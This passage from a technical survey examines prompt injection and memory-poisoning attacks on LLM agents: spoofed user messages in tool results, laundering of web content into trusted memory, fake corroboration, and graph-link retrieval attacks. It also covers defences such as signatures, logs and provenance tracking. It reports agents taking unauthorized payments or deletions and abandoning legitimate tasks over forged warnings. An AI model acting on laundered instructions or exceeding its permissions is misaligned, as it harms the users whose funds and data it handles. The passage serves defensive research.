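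An attacker can put a fake user message, complete with imitation boundary markers, into a tool result, and models often treat it as if the user had sent it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* by comparing how often models carried out a malicious task when the user really asked for it and when the request came from a fake user message in a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the real requests and 29.7% of the fake ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 was better at resisting the fake messages, with rates of 34.8% and 22.0%. In a second set of tests, with harmless everyday tasks, the fake messages succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time.

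Edelman and colleagues trace this to training. In ordinary conversations, the special tokens, visible layout and style of a message all indicate the same speaker, so a model can learn to rely on any of them. When they trained a model in a simplified setting to ignore messages that merely sounded like a user, it became more vulnerable to fake markers. Fine-tuning the much larger Qwen3.5-27B in the same way did not stop attacks with fake markers either.

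These results are compatible with the 0% for role-typed agents because the forgeries were different. Dabirsiaghi planted the same line in all nine agents, with a label in pi's style, whereas Edelman and colleagues imitated the format of the models' own input. Edelman and colleagues also assumed that no software escapes the attacker's text, which favours the attacker, and they tested agents choosing actions, not models writing summaries. The 0% therefore shows that role-typing defeats the attack that works on flattening agents. It is an open question whether a role-typed summarizer would also resist an imitation of its own model's markers, so developers would do well to escape those markers in tool results as well.

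Role-typing the input doesn't determine the role of the finished summary either. Codex role-types its input, but it put the summary in the user's position at every automatic compaction that *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* recorded. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares the finished summary with the user's real messages, so the check doesn't depend on the summarizer.

### When an agent can check the label

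The agents in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, the November 2026 study of false warnings, mostly resisted forged source tags because they could check the warnings against an authoritative record. In the document-analysis tasks behind that result, the forged tag marked the warning as verified and gave it the highest level of trust, but the approval record still listed the document as approved and unrestricted. The prompt also told the agents to seek confirmation before stopping work over a warning from a doubtful source.

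This was a fairly easy test because the warning still included text identifying it as an unverified notice from an unauthenticated sender, which a real attacker would leave out. The test covered only 15 tasks, with one run each. The experimenters also supplied the truthful tags themselves, so the study doesn't show how a working system would produce tags that an agent can trust.

Results were less reassuring on a second set of 16 document-publishing tasks. Gemini 3 Flash abandoned 38% of tasks with the forged tag, up from 25% with a truthful one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 abandoned slightly fewer with the forged tag than with a truthful one, but GPT-5.4 abandoned 62% even with truthful tags. Each of these changes amounts to one or two tasks, so they may be noise. GPT-5.4 also judged the outcomes, including its own.

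When the attacker also altered the approval record, the agents abandoned 62% to 69% of the publishing tasks. Checking the record more carefully would not have helped, because the attacker had changed the record itself.

The summarizer in a flattening agent is worse off than these agents because it has no second record to check. A log of what the furniture maker's employees wrote could serve as one, but it would protect the payment only if neither the agent nor anyone who can influence what the agent writes could add entries to it.

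## How does untrusted content gain authority when no label is forged?

Even if an attacker cannot forge a role label, ordinary processing inside the agent's system can give a claim from outside more authority. Louck names three ways this can happen: the agent summarizes outside content as its own note, a trusted tool repeats the content, or several planted items seem to confirm one another. In each case, every label can be correct under the system's rules.

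### Three routes for the Norvale account number

The note of 3 March is correctly labeled as outside content, so a careful system would not pay an invoice based on it. Self-summarization turned the note into the merged line of 15 March, which reads like a payment instruction. The new entry's writer, time and account number are right, its signature verifies, and its label "agent" follows the service's rule, but it no longer records that the account number came from a web page. If the parent link survives, software can follow it to recover that fact. In the version that Louck tests, the paraphrase breaks the link too, so nothing in the entry leads back to the page.

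A trusted-tool echo needs no rewording. Suppose the agent also saved a copy of the page to the firm's shared drive. The memory service trusts the firm's document-search tool because it searches only that drive. On 20 March the agent looks up Norvale's bank details, the tool returns the passage from the saved page, and the memory service stores it with the label "trusted tool". The label, the time and the link to the search are all accurate, since the tool did return this text, but the entry doesn't record where the tool got it.

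In manufactured corroboration, the entries keep all their provenance information. The attacker puts the same account number in a trade directory and a forum post, and the agent saves a note about each. Each note has the label "untrusted outside content" and a correct link to a different page. But a system that gives more weight to claims it finds in several places will treat the number as confirmed, because no field records that one person wrote all the pages.

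Louck, who also proposes a defence, tested these routes on eight models, with 24 runs per model and route. Without a defence, the models carried out the attacker's action in 68% of these runs on average, compared with 84% for direct attacks, in which the planted entry went through none of the three routes. Laundering helped the attacker get past checks in this test, but it didn't make the entries more persuasive. A stand-in for a filter that judges an entry's content stopped all the direct attacks but let the laundered ones succeed at the same 68% rate as with no defence. A stand-in for a check that follows links back to the source stopped manufactured corroboration, because the links to the outside pages remained, but it failed against summaries and tool echoes.

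When a summary has no usable link, the result depends on whether the link check allows or refuses entries of uncertain origin by default. In a smaller test with three models, attacks by summary succeeded in 78% of runs when the check allowed such entries and in none when it refused them. Refusing them also blocked every legitimate action that relied on one. Tool echoes succeeded in 74% of runs under both settings, because the link to the trusted tool was genuine.

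Louck wrote the stand-ins, and their fixed rules determine which entries they let through. The percentages therefore measure how often a model attempts the attacker's action once the check allows it. They don't measure how often a real summary launders a web page, which depends on the model that writes the summary.

### Laundering without immediate harm

Xu and colleagues had models write the summaries and then measured laundering and harm separately. Each of their test cases has two tasks. In Task A, the agent reads outside content, such as a web page or e-mail, and a model turns it into a memory entry. The model's instructions are to write a helpful memory and include nothing about tracking sources. In Task B, the agent retrieves the entry while working on another request. It may then take a high-risk action that neither the request nor any recorded confirmation authorizes.

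The laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the stored entry presents outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The attack success rate is the share in which the agent carries out the unauthorized action in Task B.

| Test cases | Model that wrote the memory | Malicious cases | Laundering rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
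| Tasks adapted from AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Synthetic cases | Qwen2.5-3B | 30 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic cases | Llama3-8B | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Web sandbox | Mistral-7B | 20 | 95.0% | 90.0% |

The laundering and attack success rates differ widely only in the cases from AgentDojo, a public set of banking, travel, chat and office tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. The model laundered 95 of the 96 entries, but only 8 attacks succeeded. When the agent stored the same material without summarizing it, all 96 attacks succeeded. The summaries must have removed something the attack needed, as well as the signs that the material came from outside. The missing detail may have been the exact identifier of the target, such as an account or a file, since an attack counts as successful only if the agent performs one specific action. Attacks succeeded in 49.0%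 of these cases when Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, wrote the summaries, perhaps because it kept more detail.

The memory can therefore be unsafe even when the attack's success rate is low, because the laundered entry stays in the store, where another entry could later supply the missing detail. If the payments agent's summary kept "the user pays Norvale at its new account" but dropped the account number, the attack would fail on 28 March. The agent might then accept the number from the next page that mentioned it.

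The size of the gap is less certain. With unsummarized memory, the undefended agent completed only 1 of 24 legitimate actions in the AgentDojo cases, so this setting poorly represents a working agent. Most of the models that wrote memories were also small and from 2023 and 2024.

Xu and colleagues tried two repairs that rely on the text of the entry. The first was a filter that checked the model's finished summary for signs of outside origin. Those signs were already gone, so the attack success rates stayed at 8.3% in the AgentDojo cases and 86.7% in the synthetic ones with the same model. The second was to ask the model to include readable notes about sources in the summary. Without any further check, the notes didn't stop the agent from acting on the content, and the success rates rose to 21.9% and 96.7%.

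### The same claim with and without the user's authority

Whether a summary has raised a claim's authority depends on the history behind it, so a test has to control that history. Zhan and colleagues did this with pairs of histories built from 50 recorded conversations in which an agent helps a user with airline, retail or telecom matters. They added a claim containing an exact value to each pair, and the claim comes from the user in only one of the two histories.

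The test uses 350 pairs of histories, each with one authorized and one unauthorized version, covering seven kinds of unwarranted step. For example, a third party's report becomes a fact about the user, an outside procedure becomes a standing rule, or the assistant's own suggestion becomes the user's decision. The later request leaves out the value, so the agent has to find it in memory. Software then checks whether the agent took one exact action, which is correct after the authorized history and an error after the unauthorized one.

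The first test covers only the writing of memory. Zhan and colleagues tested seven current models, each with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta. Another model judged whether each memory entry implied uses that its source did not permit. Such entries appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the remaining combination, the model left out all 350 unauthorized claims.

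Omission also explains why the average upgrade rate was only 17.8%. The models omitted 74.0% of the unauthorized claims and kept 8.2% with their source's limits intact. Roughly two thirds of the claims that reached memory had therefore gained authority. GPT-5.5 had the lowest upgrade rate, 5.2%, but it kept only 11.2% of the unauthorized claims and upgraded nearly half of those.

To remove the effect of omission, Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, without saying whether the user had authorized it. Under the plainest instructions, retention of unauthorized claims rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Also telling the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced upgrades to 9.9%, with almost the same retention. The models can evidently maintain the distinction when asked, but they still lost it in about one in eight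 of the claims they kept. An attacker would try to make a claim look worth keeping, so the rates for claims that reach memory are probably more relevant to an attack than the 17.8% average.

The second test covers only the action. The researchers supplied each memory entry themselves, with or without its source, and gave some entries a separate label stating what the entry could authorize.

| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions taken |
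|---|---|---|
| Claim with no source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with no source, plus a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with no source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source named in the text, plus a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without a source or label, the agents acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorized the action, since nothing in the entry distinguished the two cases. A general warning made them act less often in both cases. Naming the source in the text helped much less than a separate label, which fits Xu and colleagues' result with readable notes. But the labels did not work equally well on every model. GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases when a claim that named no source was correctly labeled.

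In the third test, Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the memory and acted on it. Without labels, it took the unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). It had kept the claim in only 139 of the 350, so it acted on 42.4% of the claims it kept. The researchers then had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, pick out the message that supported each memory entry, and software turned that message's role into an authority label. Unauthorized actions fell to zero, while authorized ones went from 139 to 140 of 350.

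That zero is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. Zhan and colleagues chose the acting model by how well it obeyed correct labels, so a model such as GPT-5.4 mini would probably have done worse. The method also needs truthful role fields in the history, and agents lose those fields when they flatten a conversation before summarizing it. The benchmark assumes that no tool result can authorize an action, so it doesn't test whether labels would catch an echo from a trusted tool.

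### Permissions that nobody granted

In February 2026, an e-mail agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had asked it only to review, although nobody had attacked the agent. Compaction had removed the owner's instruction to confirm before acting, according to a report in The San Francisco Standard that Cerruti and colleagues cite.

Cerruti and colleagues tested how often this kind of error arises when a model keeps a record of permissions up to date. They invented office histories containing grants, amendments and revocations, mixed with outdated statements and remarks by people with no power to grant permissions. A writer model turns each history into a memory, and an executor model later receives only that memory and a request. A ledger hidden from both models replays the valid changes to determine whether the request is authorized. The requests come in pairs that differ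 in one field, such as purchase category, so that one is authorized and the other falls just outside the permission.

The study used seven writers and two executors. The table shows the share of unauthorized requests that the executors carried out.

| How the writer kept the record | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
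| Structured fields, written once from the full history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Free text, updated after each batch of messages | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Structured fields, updated after each batch of messages | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |

When the writer updates its record, it sees only the previous version and the latest messages, so it carries early mistakes forward. Structured fields did not prevent these mistakes, but they let software compare the record with the ledger. The updated records wrongly authorized 25.9% of the unauthorized requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. The researchers wrote these requests to test the edges of each permission, so the rates would presumably be much lower for a firm's ordinary requests.

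Once a false permission was in the record, the executors acted on it in 386 of 390 trials. With the record corrected and nothing else changed, they carried out the unauthorized request in 1 of 390. In an earlier check, neither executor made a mistake with correct records. This is strong evidence that the memory caused the unauthorized actions, and that a more careful executor would offer little protection.

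In procurement and finance, the false permissions came mostly from misreading: someone without the power to grant a permission mentioned an old one, and the writer recorded it as current. In a controlled version of the procurement test, the record wrongly authorized 0.5% of unauthorized requests when nobody repeated an old permission, 17.5% after two repetitions and 13.4% after four. In cybersecurity, the usual cause was a failed update. The software rejected the writer's changes as invalid, allowed one more attempt, and kept the previous record if that also failed. If the rejected change was a revocation, the old permission stayed in force.

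An agent's own log can also become a source of permissions. When Cerruti and colleagues added a line about each of the executor's decisions to the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. By the third round, unauthorized actions had risen by less than three percentage points, but legitimate actions were 14.3 points below the control. The furniture maker's agent could pay the wrong account once, log the payment, and later treat the log as approval for that account.

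The researchers tested two safeguards that use fixed code on structured records. One, source filtering, keeps a permission only if every message it cites comes from someone authorized to grant it. This reduced unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted genuine permissions whose records also cited a colleague who lacked that authority. Some false permissions remained because they cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed.

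With event-based memory, the writer only lists what changed in each batch of messages, and code applies those changes to the record. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%. The writer often overlooked changes. Missing a new permission blocks legitimate work, and missing a revocation leaves an old permission active. In finance, legitimate actions fell to 28% with source filtering and 24% with event-based memory, rates that few firms would accept. Neither safeguard helped in cybersecurity.

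Rebuilding the record from the full history after every three batches worked better. It cut unauthorized actions to 5.6% in procurement, 6.6% in cybersecurity and 0.7% in finance without a noticeable loss of legitimate ones, though the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The finance figure is misleadingly low because those histories ended on a rebuild. In one procurement test, the executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

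### Metadata that the software drops

Provenance can also disappear when no model misreads anything. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM has deployed in its own products. After each task, a model writes short lessons about what the agent should do differently. A consolidation stage then merges similar lessons into guidelines and stores the number of lessons that support each guideline. The system can later use that number, and the task each lesson came from, to choose which guidelines the agent receives.

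An earlier version of the consolidation stage rebuilt each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields. It dropped all other fields without an error, including the count and a tag that another team relied on, which recorded how the guideline had been generated. A separate bug counted a lesson twice whenever the model repeated that lesson's number within a merge. An automated code reviewer caught this bug before any person did.

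The missing fields are a loss of provenance. The double counting is closer to manufactured corroboration, because it makes one lesson look like two that agree. Even a correct count shows only how often the agent reached the same conclusion. One guideline with a high count was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page.

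Jayaram and colleagues reported faults in their own product, with no attacker involved, and none of the lost fields they name was an origin label. But the same code would have dropped an origin label that wasn't on its list. If the Norvale note had gone through that code, the merged entry would have had no recorded origin, and the payment would have depended on whether the next check treated a missing origin as untrusted or harmless.

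### Wording or data format?

Developers can trace the losses that come from the data format to specific code and test for them. IBM's system now has an automated test that requires the counts after consolidation to add up to the original number of lessons. Any lesson that the model leaves out of a merge goes through unchanged. A similar rule for origin labels could require every stage that creates an entry to copy the labels of the entries it used. For a trusted-tool echo, the missing information is the tool's input, so the format needs a field to record it.

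A test that looks for gaps in a record can't detect a change of wording. In Cerruti and colleagues' procurement example, a permission for lunches becomes one for lunches and reception refreshments. The record is still complete, correctly formatted and linked to a real grant. To find the error, a person or program has to compare the record's meaning with the original messages. Developers can reduce these errors by giving the writer better instructions or having it reread the full history.

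A source note written into the text is also part of the text, even if it looks like a field. The paper *silence is endorsement* examines this in handoffs, where an explicit "(UNVERIFIED)" tag can be dropped or weakened while the claim survives. It calls this verification-status laundering, which can happen by accident during summarization or because someone deliberately presents an unverified claim as settled. Software could keep the same information in a separate field that the model rewriting the text cannot change.

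Both kinds of loss affect the merged Norvale line. The model didn't mention that the source was a web page, and the memory service used a single label for both writer and origin, which it set to "agent". If the service had separate fields for the two, the model's omission would matter much less, because the entry would still have the page's label.

Cerruti and colleagues found that a remedy for one kind of loss can make the other worse. They told the writers to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted. Where misreading was the main problem, the instruction helped a lot: the procurement agents carried out 8.5% of unauthorized requests instead of 26.6%, and the finance agents 11.8% instead of 45.9%. In cybersecurity, where failed updates were the main problem, unauthorized actions rose from 10.5% to 20.4%. Failed updates of critical messages became about 1.7 times as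 common, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Doubling the space for the record removed much of the original cybersecurity problem, but extra space made no clear difference in procurement.

Neither kind of remedy would help against manufactured corroboration, where nothing is missing from the three notes. To discount them, a system would need to know whether the pages had independent authors, and the agent cannot reliably tell that from the pages.

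## What do signatures, logs and format checks prove about an entry?

Many proposed defences begin with deterministic checks, which are fixed rules in code that give the same result for the same input. They are fast, and persuasive wording does not affect them. The merged Norvale line of 15 March would pass all the checks described below, because nobody altered it after the agent wrote it. The checks are still worth having, because without them an attacker with access to the store could edit a label.

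### Hashes, signatures, logs and schema checks

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and changing one digit of Norvale's account number gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But a hash stored next to an entry doesn't prevent tampering, because anyone who can edit the entry can also replace the hash. The system has to store the hash where that person can't change it, or sign it.

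A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from the entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but cannot produce a valid one for a different text. In *MemLineage*, each registered writer, such as the user or the agent, has a key pair, and the signature covers every field of the entry except the signature itself. If the check fails, the software drops the entry before it reaches the model.

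The check also depends on a reliable list of who owns each key. An attacker who could register a new key under the agent's name could sign entries as the agent, so the software refuses to register the same name twice.

An append-only log shows that the memory service recorded an entry and that nobody has since removed or replaced it. Most designs use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root:

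$L_i = H(0 \parallel x_i)$ and $T(a,b) = H(1 \parallel a \parallel b)$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $x_i$ is an entry, $L_i$ is its hash, $a$ and $b$ are neighbouring hashes, and $\parallel$ joins two pieces of data. The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent an attacker from presenting a pair of hashes as an entry. Altering a recorded entry would change the root, so anyone who kept a copy of the earlier root can detect the change. Proving that one entry is among 256 takes only eight other hashes.

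Someone other than the log's operator should hold those copies. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log of agents' actions whose roots are sealed and timestamped at intervals, so that an auditor can check the log without trusting the firm that runs it.

A schema check tests whether an entry has the right form, for example whether the time is a valid time and the origin label is one of the permitted values. In IBM's consolidation code, a schema check that required the right fields would have caught the missing metadata. But it would still have accepted a wrong origin label, as long as the label was one of the permitted values.

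| Check | What it establishes about the note of 3 March | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The payments agent's key signed exactly this text and these fields | Whether the web page misled the agent |
| Hash of the saved page | Nobody has changed the saved copy since the agent made it | Whether the page was right about the account |
| Merkle log | The service recorded the note, and nobody has removed or replaced it | Whether the note is still current |
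| Schema check | The note has a label, a time and a parent link in the correct format | Whether the label, time and link are correct |

These checks are fast. In *MemLineage*, verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, far less time than a call to a language model takes.

### Tampering that a careful verifier catches

Saidi (2026), in *MutMem V2*, extends the earlier *MutMem* design so that an outside reviewer can check a memory search afterwards. The memory system exports a bundle of records showing who asked, under what permission, what the search returned and where each result came from. A search with $r$ results must produce exactly $13 + 5r$ records, thirteen about the search as a whole and five about each result. A separate program then checks the hashes and signatures, and whether the records agree with one another. It is designed to detect these kinds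 of tampering:

- Substitution, where somebody swaps an entry or an identity for another. The hashes or signatures then no longer match.
- Replay, where somebody reuses an old request with a genuine signature. Each signed request includes a one-time number, the time and the address it was meant for.
- Omission, where somebody leaves out one of the results. The number of records is then wrong, and the signed receipt also states how many results there were.
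- Reordering, where somebody moves a result up or down the list. The order of the results goes into the Merkle root.
- Stale authority, where somebody uses a permission or key after its withdrawal. The bundle includes the relevant validity periods and revocations.

Saidi built two verifiers in different programming languages with no shared code, and they gave the same verdict and reason in all 72 test cases. Their agreement is good evidence that the rules are precise enough to implement twice, but it does not measure how well the system resists attacks. No outside team has repeated the experiments.

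Saidi states that the verifier cannot check whether signed content is true or stop a storage administrator from destroying the records. Saidi also notes that the reviewer must get the master key's fingerprint from outside the bundle, and that an attacker who replaced both the records and every outside reference to that key could present a complete forgery with no inconsistencies.

A poisoning test of the earlier version shows that an entry's integrity is separate from its truth. The system kept all 500 planted passages in its store and relied on a different mechanism, signed labels marking them as suspect, to keep them out of search results.

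*PCM* (2026), a protocol for verifiable messages between agents, adds that a signed record shows that something happened but not that it still holds. For example, somebody may cancel a booking after it is recorded. *PCM* also cannot prove that the records are complete, because the sender chooses which ones to disclose. *Mandato* proposes giving an auditor the entire log, which helps, but the chain of hashes won't reveal an event that the software never logged, because the omission leaves no gap.

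### When the agent signs a laundered summary

Srivastava and He, who designed MemoryGraft, suggested that agents sign the memories they write. *MemLineage* tests this idea against three families of attack, with only signatures and a Merkle log as protection.

The signatures stopped an attack modelled on AgentPoison because no registered writer had signed the planted entries. They failed against an attack modelled on MemoryGraft, in which the harmful text arrives by a normal route and the agent signs it when saving it. They also failed when the attacker planted material only on outside pages and the agent's summary turned it into a harmful entry. The agent had written the summary, so the signature was valid and the harmful action went ahead.

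The researchers also scripted a two-session example similar to the supplier case. The software summarized an outside vendor's document and signed the summary with the user's key. In the next session, the signature-only system treated the summary as trusted, found no parent entries, and allowed an e-mail that the document had prompted.

The results for the three families are all-or-nothing because the agent was a fixed script. They show what the signature check lets through, but not how often a real model would write such a summary. The same researchers built the attacks, the signature-only version and the defence. The defence blocked all three families by also recording which entries influenced each new one.

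In a smaller test with GPT-5.3-Codex, signatures also did not reduce the number of successful attacks. The test covered six combinations of a banking task and an attack, and the attack succeeded in one of the six both with signatures and with no defence. When the researchers set up the agent to trust text returned by its tools, the attack succeeded in all six under both conditions.

### Meeting a format check without substance

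A stricter schema could require every entry to define its terms, cite its evidence and state the period it covers. *CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) describes a system with these requirements for documents entering a shared collection. The system wasn't designed for agent memory, but its checks work the same way. It requires the evidence to be a commit in git, software that records each change to a set of files under its own hash.

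Hadley, who heads the foundation behind the system, points out that someone who knows the rules can satisfy each one without providing anything useful. For example, a circular definition counts as a definition. A writer can invent a finding, save it in a real commit and cite that commit, which gives the finding a genuine hash. A writer can also choose the period that makes the evidence look best.

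The payments agent could produce similar entries unintentionally. In its note, it could cite "confirmed supplier details" as the reason for trusting the account number, but define confirmed details as those it has recorded as confirmed. The parent link could lead to a real log entry that only repeats the web page's claim. The note would still pass a schema check because every required field is filled in.

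Hadley found almost no correlation between passing the format check and having sound content. The correlation coefficient $\varphi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation, was −0.01 for 480 synthetic texts, and 0.00 for both 124 texts on a specialized subject and 47 real texts that included retracted papers. The check also accepted 98% of 62 texts that another model had written to get past the system.

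These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Three language models supplied the labels by judging the prose alone, and they flagged none of the abstracts that journals had retracted for fraud. A text labelled sound may therefore only look sound to a model. Hadley also describes the data behind the −0.01 correlation as a balanced two-by-two design. If that means equal numbers of sound and unsound texts with and without proper citations, the design guaranteed a result near zero.

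The benchmark therefore confirms that the format check doesn't test whether an entry is true, but it can't show how often well-formed entries are false in practice. Careful writers may well produce better-formed entries, but checking the format would not protect against an attacker who also knows it.

Hadley tested checks that also consider the content. One looked for support elsewhere in the collection and reached a $\varphi$ of 0.41 on the specialized texts, but it rejected 72% of the true claims because nothing else there supported them. When the tested claims were left in the collection by mistake, $\varphi$ rose to 1.0, since each true claim could then serve as its own evidence. An agent that checked the new Norvale account number against its own memory could make the same mistake by counting the note of 3 March as support.

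### Changing which authentic entry the agent retrieves

Even if every entry in the store is true, correctly labelled and signed, an attacker may be able to influence which ones the agent sees. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that store text together with a network of links between people, places and facts. Some of these systems use the links to decide which passages to retrieve. An attacker who can add links can change the results without adding any text for the agent to read.

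Suppose the furniture maker's memory holds two authentic entries, one with the bank account of Norvale Timber and the other with the account of Norvale Transport, an unrelated firm. An attacker adds links that make the transport firm's entry rank highly in searches about the timber merchant. The agent may then pay the wrong firm, even though the entry it used is true and has a valid signature.

The search method in the main experiments is Personalized PageRank. It works like a walk through the network that starts at the items matching the question and follows links at random, with a fixed chance of returning to a starting point at each step. The search ranks passages by the share of time the walk spends at each one. For a passage $\gamma$, that share is

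$\pi(\gamma) = \alpha\, s(\gamma) + \alpha \sum_{t \geq 1} (1-\alpha)^t (P^t s)(\gamma)$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of returning (one half in the experiments), $s$ gives the probability of starting at each item, and $P$ gives the probability of following each link. New links change $P$ but not $s$, so an attacker cannot reduce the first term. Passages that match the question directly keep at least this share, and those that the search finds only through a chain of links are easier to displace. The correct passage usually stayed in the results even when an attack worked, but a wrong one joined it or moved above it.

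In the largest action test, the agent had to answer a general-knowledge question and send a transfer to the answer. The attack misdirected 28 of 499 transfers, or 5.6%. In one case, the agent chose the Boston Bruins instead of Boston, Massachusetts. The researchers counted only cases that the agent got right without an attack. The transfers were entries in a test ledger and involved no money, although the paper calls them real and irreversible.

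A check on the provenance of the retrieved passages allowed all 28 transfers, but the paper classifies only 18 cases in this test as harmful with fully authenticated evidence. It is unclear why the numbers differ. The attacker in this test knew the right answer. In a separate question-answering test, the attacker caused errors in 4.8% of cases with that knowledge and 4.0% without it.

The attacker needs a way to add links, for instance by taking over another agent that shares the memory. When the attacker could add only text, none of 35 attempts caused harm without the planted text itself appearing in the evidence, so the Norvale web page alone would probably not be enough. The attack also depends on the search method. The product Mem0, which by default compares only the meaning of texts, returned the same results after the attack.

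Fei and colleagues argue that checking the provenance of retrieved passages can never detect this attack. A provenance check raises an alarm if the evidence for the agent's answer contains an unauthenticated item. A selection check raises an alarm if removing links from unauthenticated writers from the network changes the answer.

The argument requires that the model always give the same answer from the same passages, and that unauthenticated material affect the answer only by appearing in the evidence or by changing the selection. If all the evidence is authenticated but the two answers differ, only the selection check raises an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the definitions.

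They also conclude that no defence can close the gap only by filtering or reordering the retrieved passages. This conclusion is less certain, because their proof assumes that the search has missed the right passage. If that passage is in the results, a better ranking could correct the answer. One reordering method they tested corrected 7 of 18 such cases, but it raised the overall error rate from 5.4% to 7.8%. The argument also does not rule out measures outside the memory, such as asking an employee to confirm the payee.

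Their own defence, AuthSelect, repeats the same search without any links written by unauthenticated writers, even those that connect two authenticated entries, and compares the two answers. If they differ, the agent uses the second answer or asks for confirmation, depending on what is at stake. AuthSelect prevented all 28 misdirected transfers.

AuthSelect had an advantage in these tests because the software took a snapshot of the network before the attack and could identify every link added afterwards. A working system would need a reliable label on each link. In the question-answering test, when AuthSelect could identify only 60% of the planted links, the error rate was 3.5%, not far below the 4.8% without a defence.

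AuthSelect added 2 to 3% to the response time and lost no correct answers on ordinary questions. But that test contained no unauthenticated links, so searches with and without AuthSelect were bound to give the same result. In a separate test of nine cases where such links were useful, removing all of them lost every correct answer. Allowing the links for low-risk answers, but not for actions that needed authenticated support, avoided the loss.

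Laundering can affect links as well as text. If the payments agent reads a stranger's page and records a connection between two firms, the system may label the link as the agent's own. The formal model behind AuthSelect would give that link the lowest trust level among its sources, but the version Fei and colleagues tested has no general mechanism for tracking this.

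## Can a system trace a claim's source after a model has rewritten it?

A signature identifies who wrote an entry, but not what material the writer used. *MemLineage* therefore combines signatures with a graph that records which earlier entries the model had in its context when it wrote each new one. If the payments agent rewrites the Norvale note five times, the graph should still lead from the last version back to the web page. Software can then refuse a payment that depends on the page, or withdraw everything derived from it once the fraud is discovered.

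### How an untrusted label passes from entry to entry

When the agent writes a new entry $c$, the software links it to its parents, which are all the entries $p$ in the context window at the time. Each link has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new text. Only links with a weight above a threshold $\tau$ count.

The trust labels are numbers, and a higher number means less trust: 0 for trusted text, 1 for text derived from trusted entries, 2 for text derived from untrusted entries, and 3 for outside content. A new entry gets its label from this rule:

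$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$

Here $P_c$ is the set of parents, and the term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new entry takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents. Suppose the parents of the merged line of 15 March are the web note and three notes from employees. If the link to the web note is strong, the merged line gets label 3, however many trusted notes went into it.

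A gate between the agent and its tools enforces the label. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, the gate finds the retrieved entries that supplied the action's details and reads the labels the software attached to them, without asking the model which entries it used. If any of those labels is 2 or 3, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace a single value. If the agent proposes the web page's account number and a trusted bill contains a different one, the gate can substitute the bill's number and let the payment go ahead.

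The paper's central theorem, Untrusted-Path Persistence, applies to a chain of entries $p_0 \to p_1 \to \cdots \to p_k = c$. If $p_0$ is untrusted (a label of 2 or more) and every link has a weight above $\tau$, then $c$ is also untrusted. The proof is by induction along the chain, since an untrusted parent makes its child untrusted whenever the link between them has a weight above $\tau$.

This follows almost directly from the rule, so the theorem is useful only when its condition holds. The software must have recorded every link and estimated each link's weight above the threshold, or the trace fails.

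### Estimating how much one entry influenced another

*MemLineage* offers three ways to set the weights:

- The coarse method gives a weight of 1 to every entry that was in the context, whether or not the model used it.
- A second language model can score each parent's influence on the new text from 0 to 1.
- If the developer can inspect the model's internals, software can add up the attention that the model paid to each parent while writing. This requires a model with open weights.

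The coarse method catches every parent the software has recorded, but it labels too many entries. If the payments agent reads twenty notes while tidying its memory, every entry it writes in that session inherits the web note's label, even one about an employee's delivery instructions. The scoring model is meant to reduce this over-labeling. The researchers left measuring the attention method to later work.

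A single score per parent can also be misleading. If a long summary of the month's supplier news takes only the account number from the Norvale page, a judge could reasonably give that link a low weight, even though the account number determines where the money goes.

*LMLineage* (2026) traces sentences instead of whole entries. In a recorded OpenClaw session with two compactions, it attributed one sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. In another example, an investigator could click on the sentence behind a destructive command to reach the web text that had introduced it. Both are demonstrations, and a quantitative evaluation of the method for cleaning up compacted text was still in progress.

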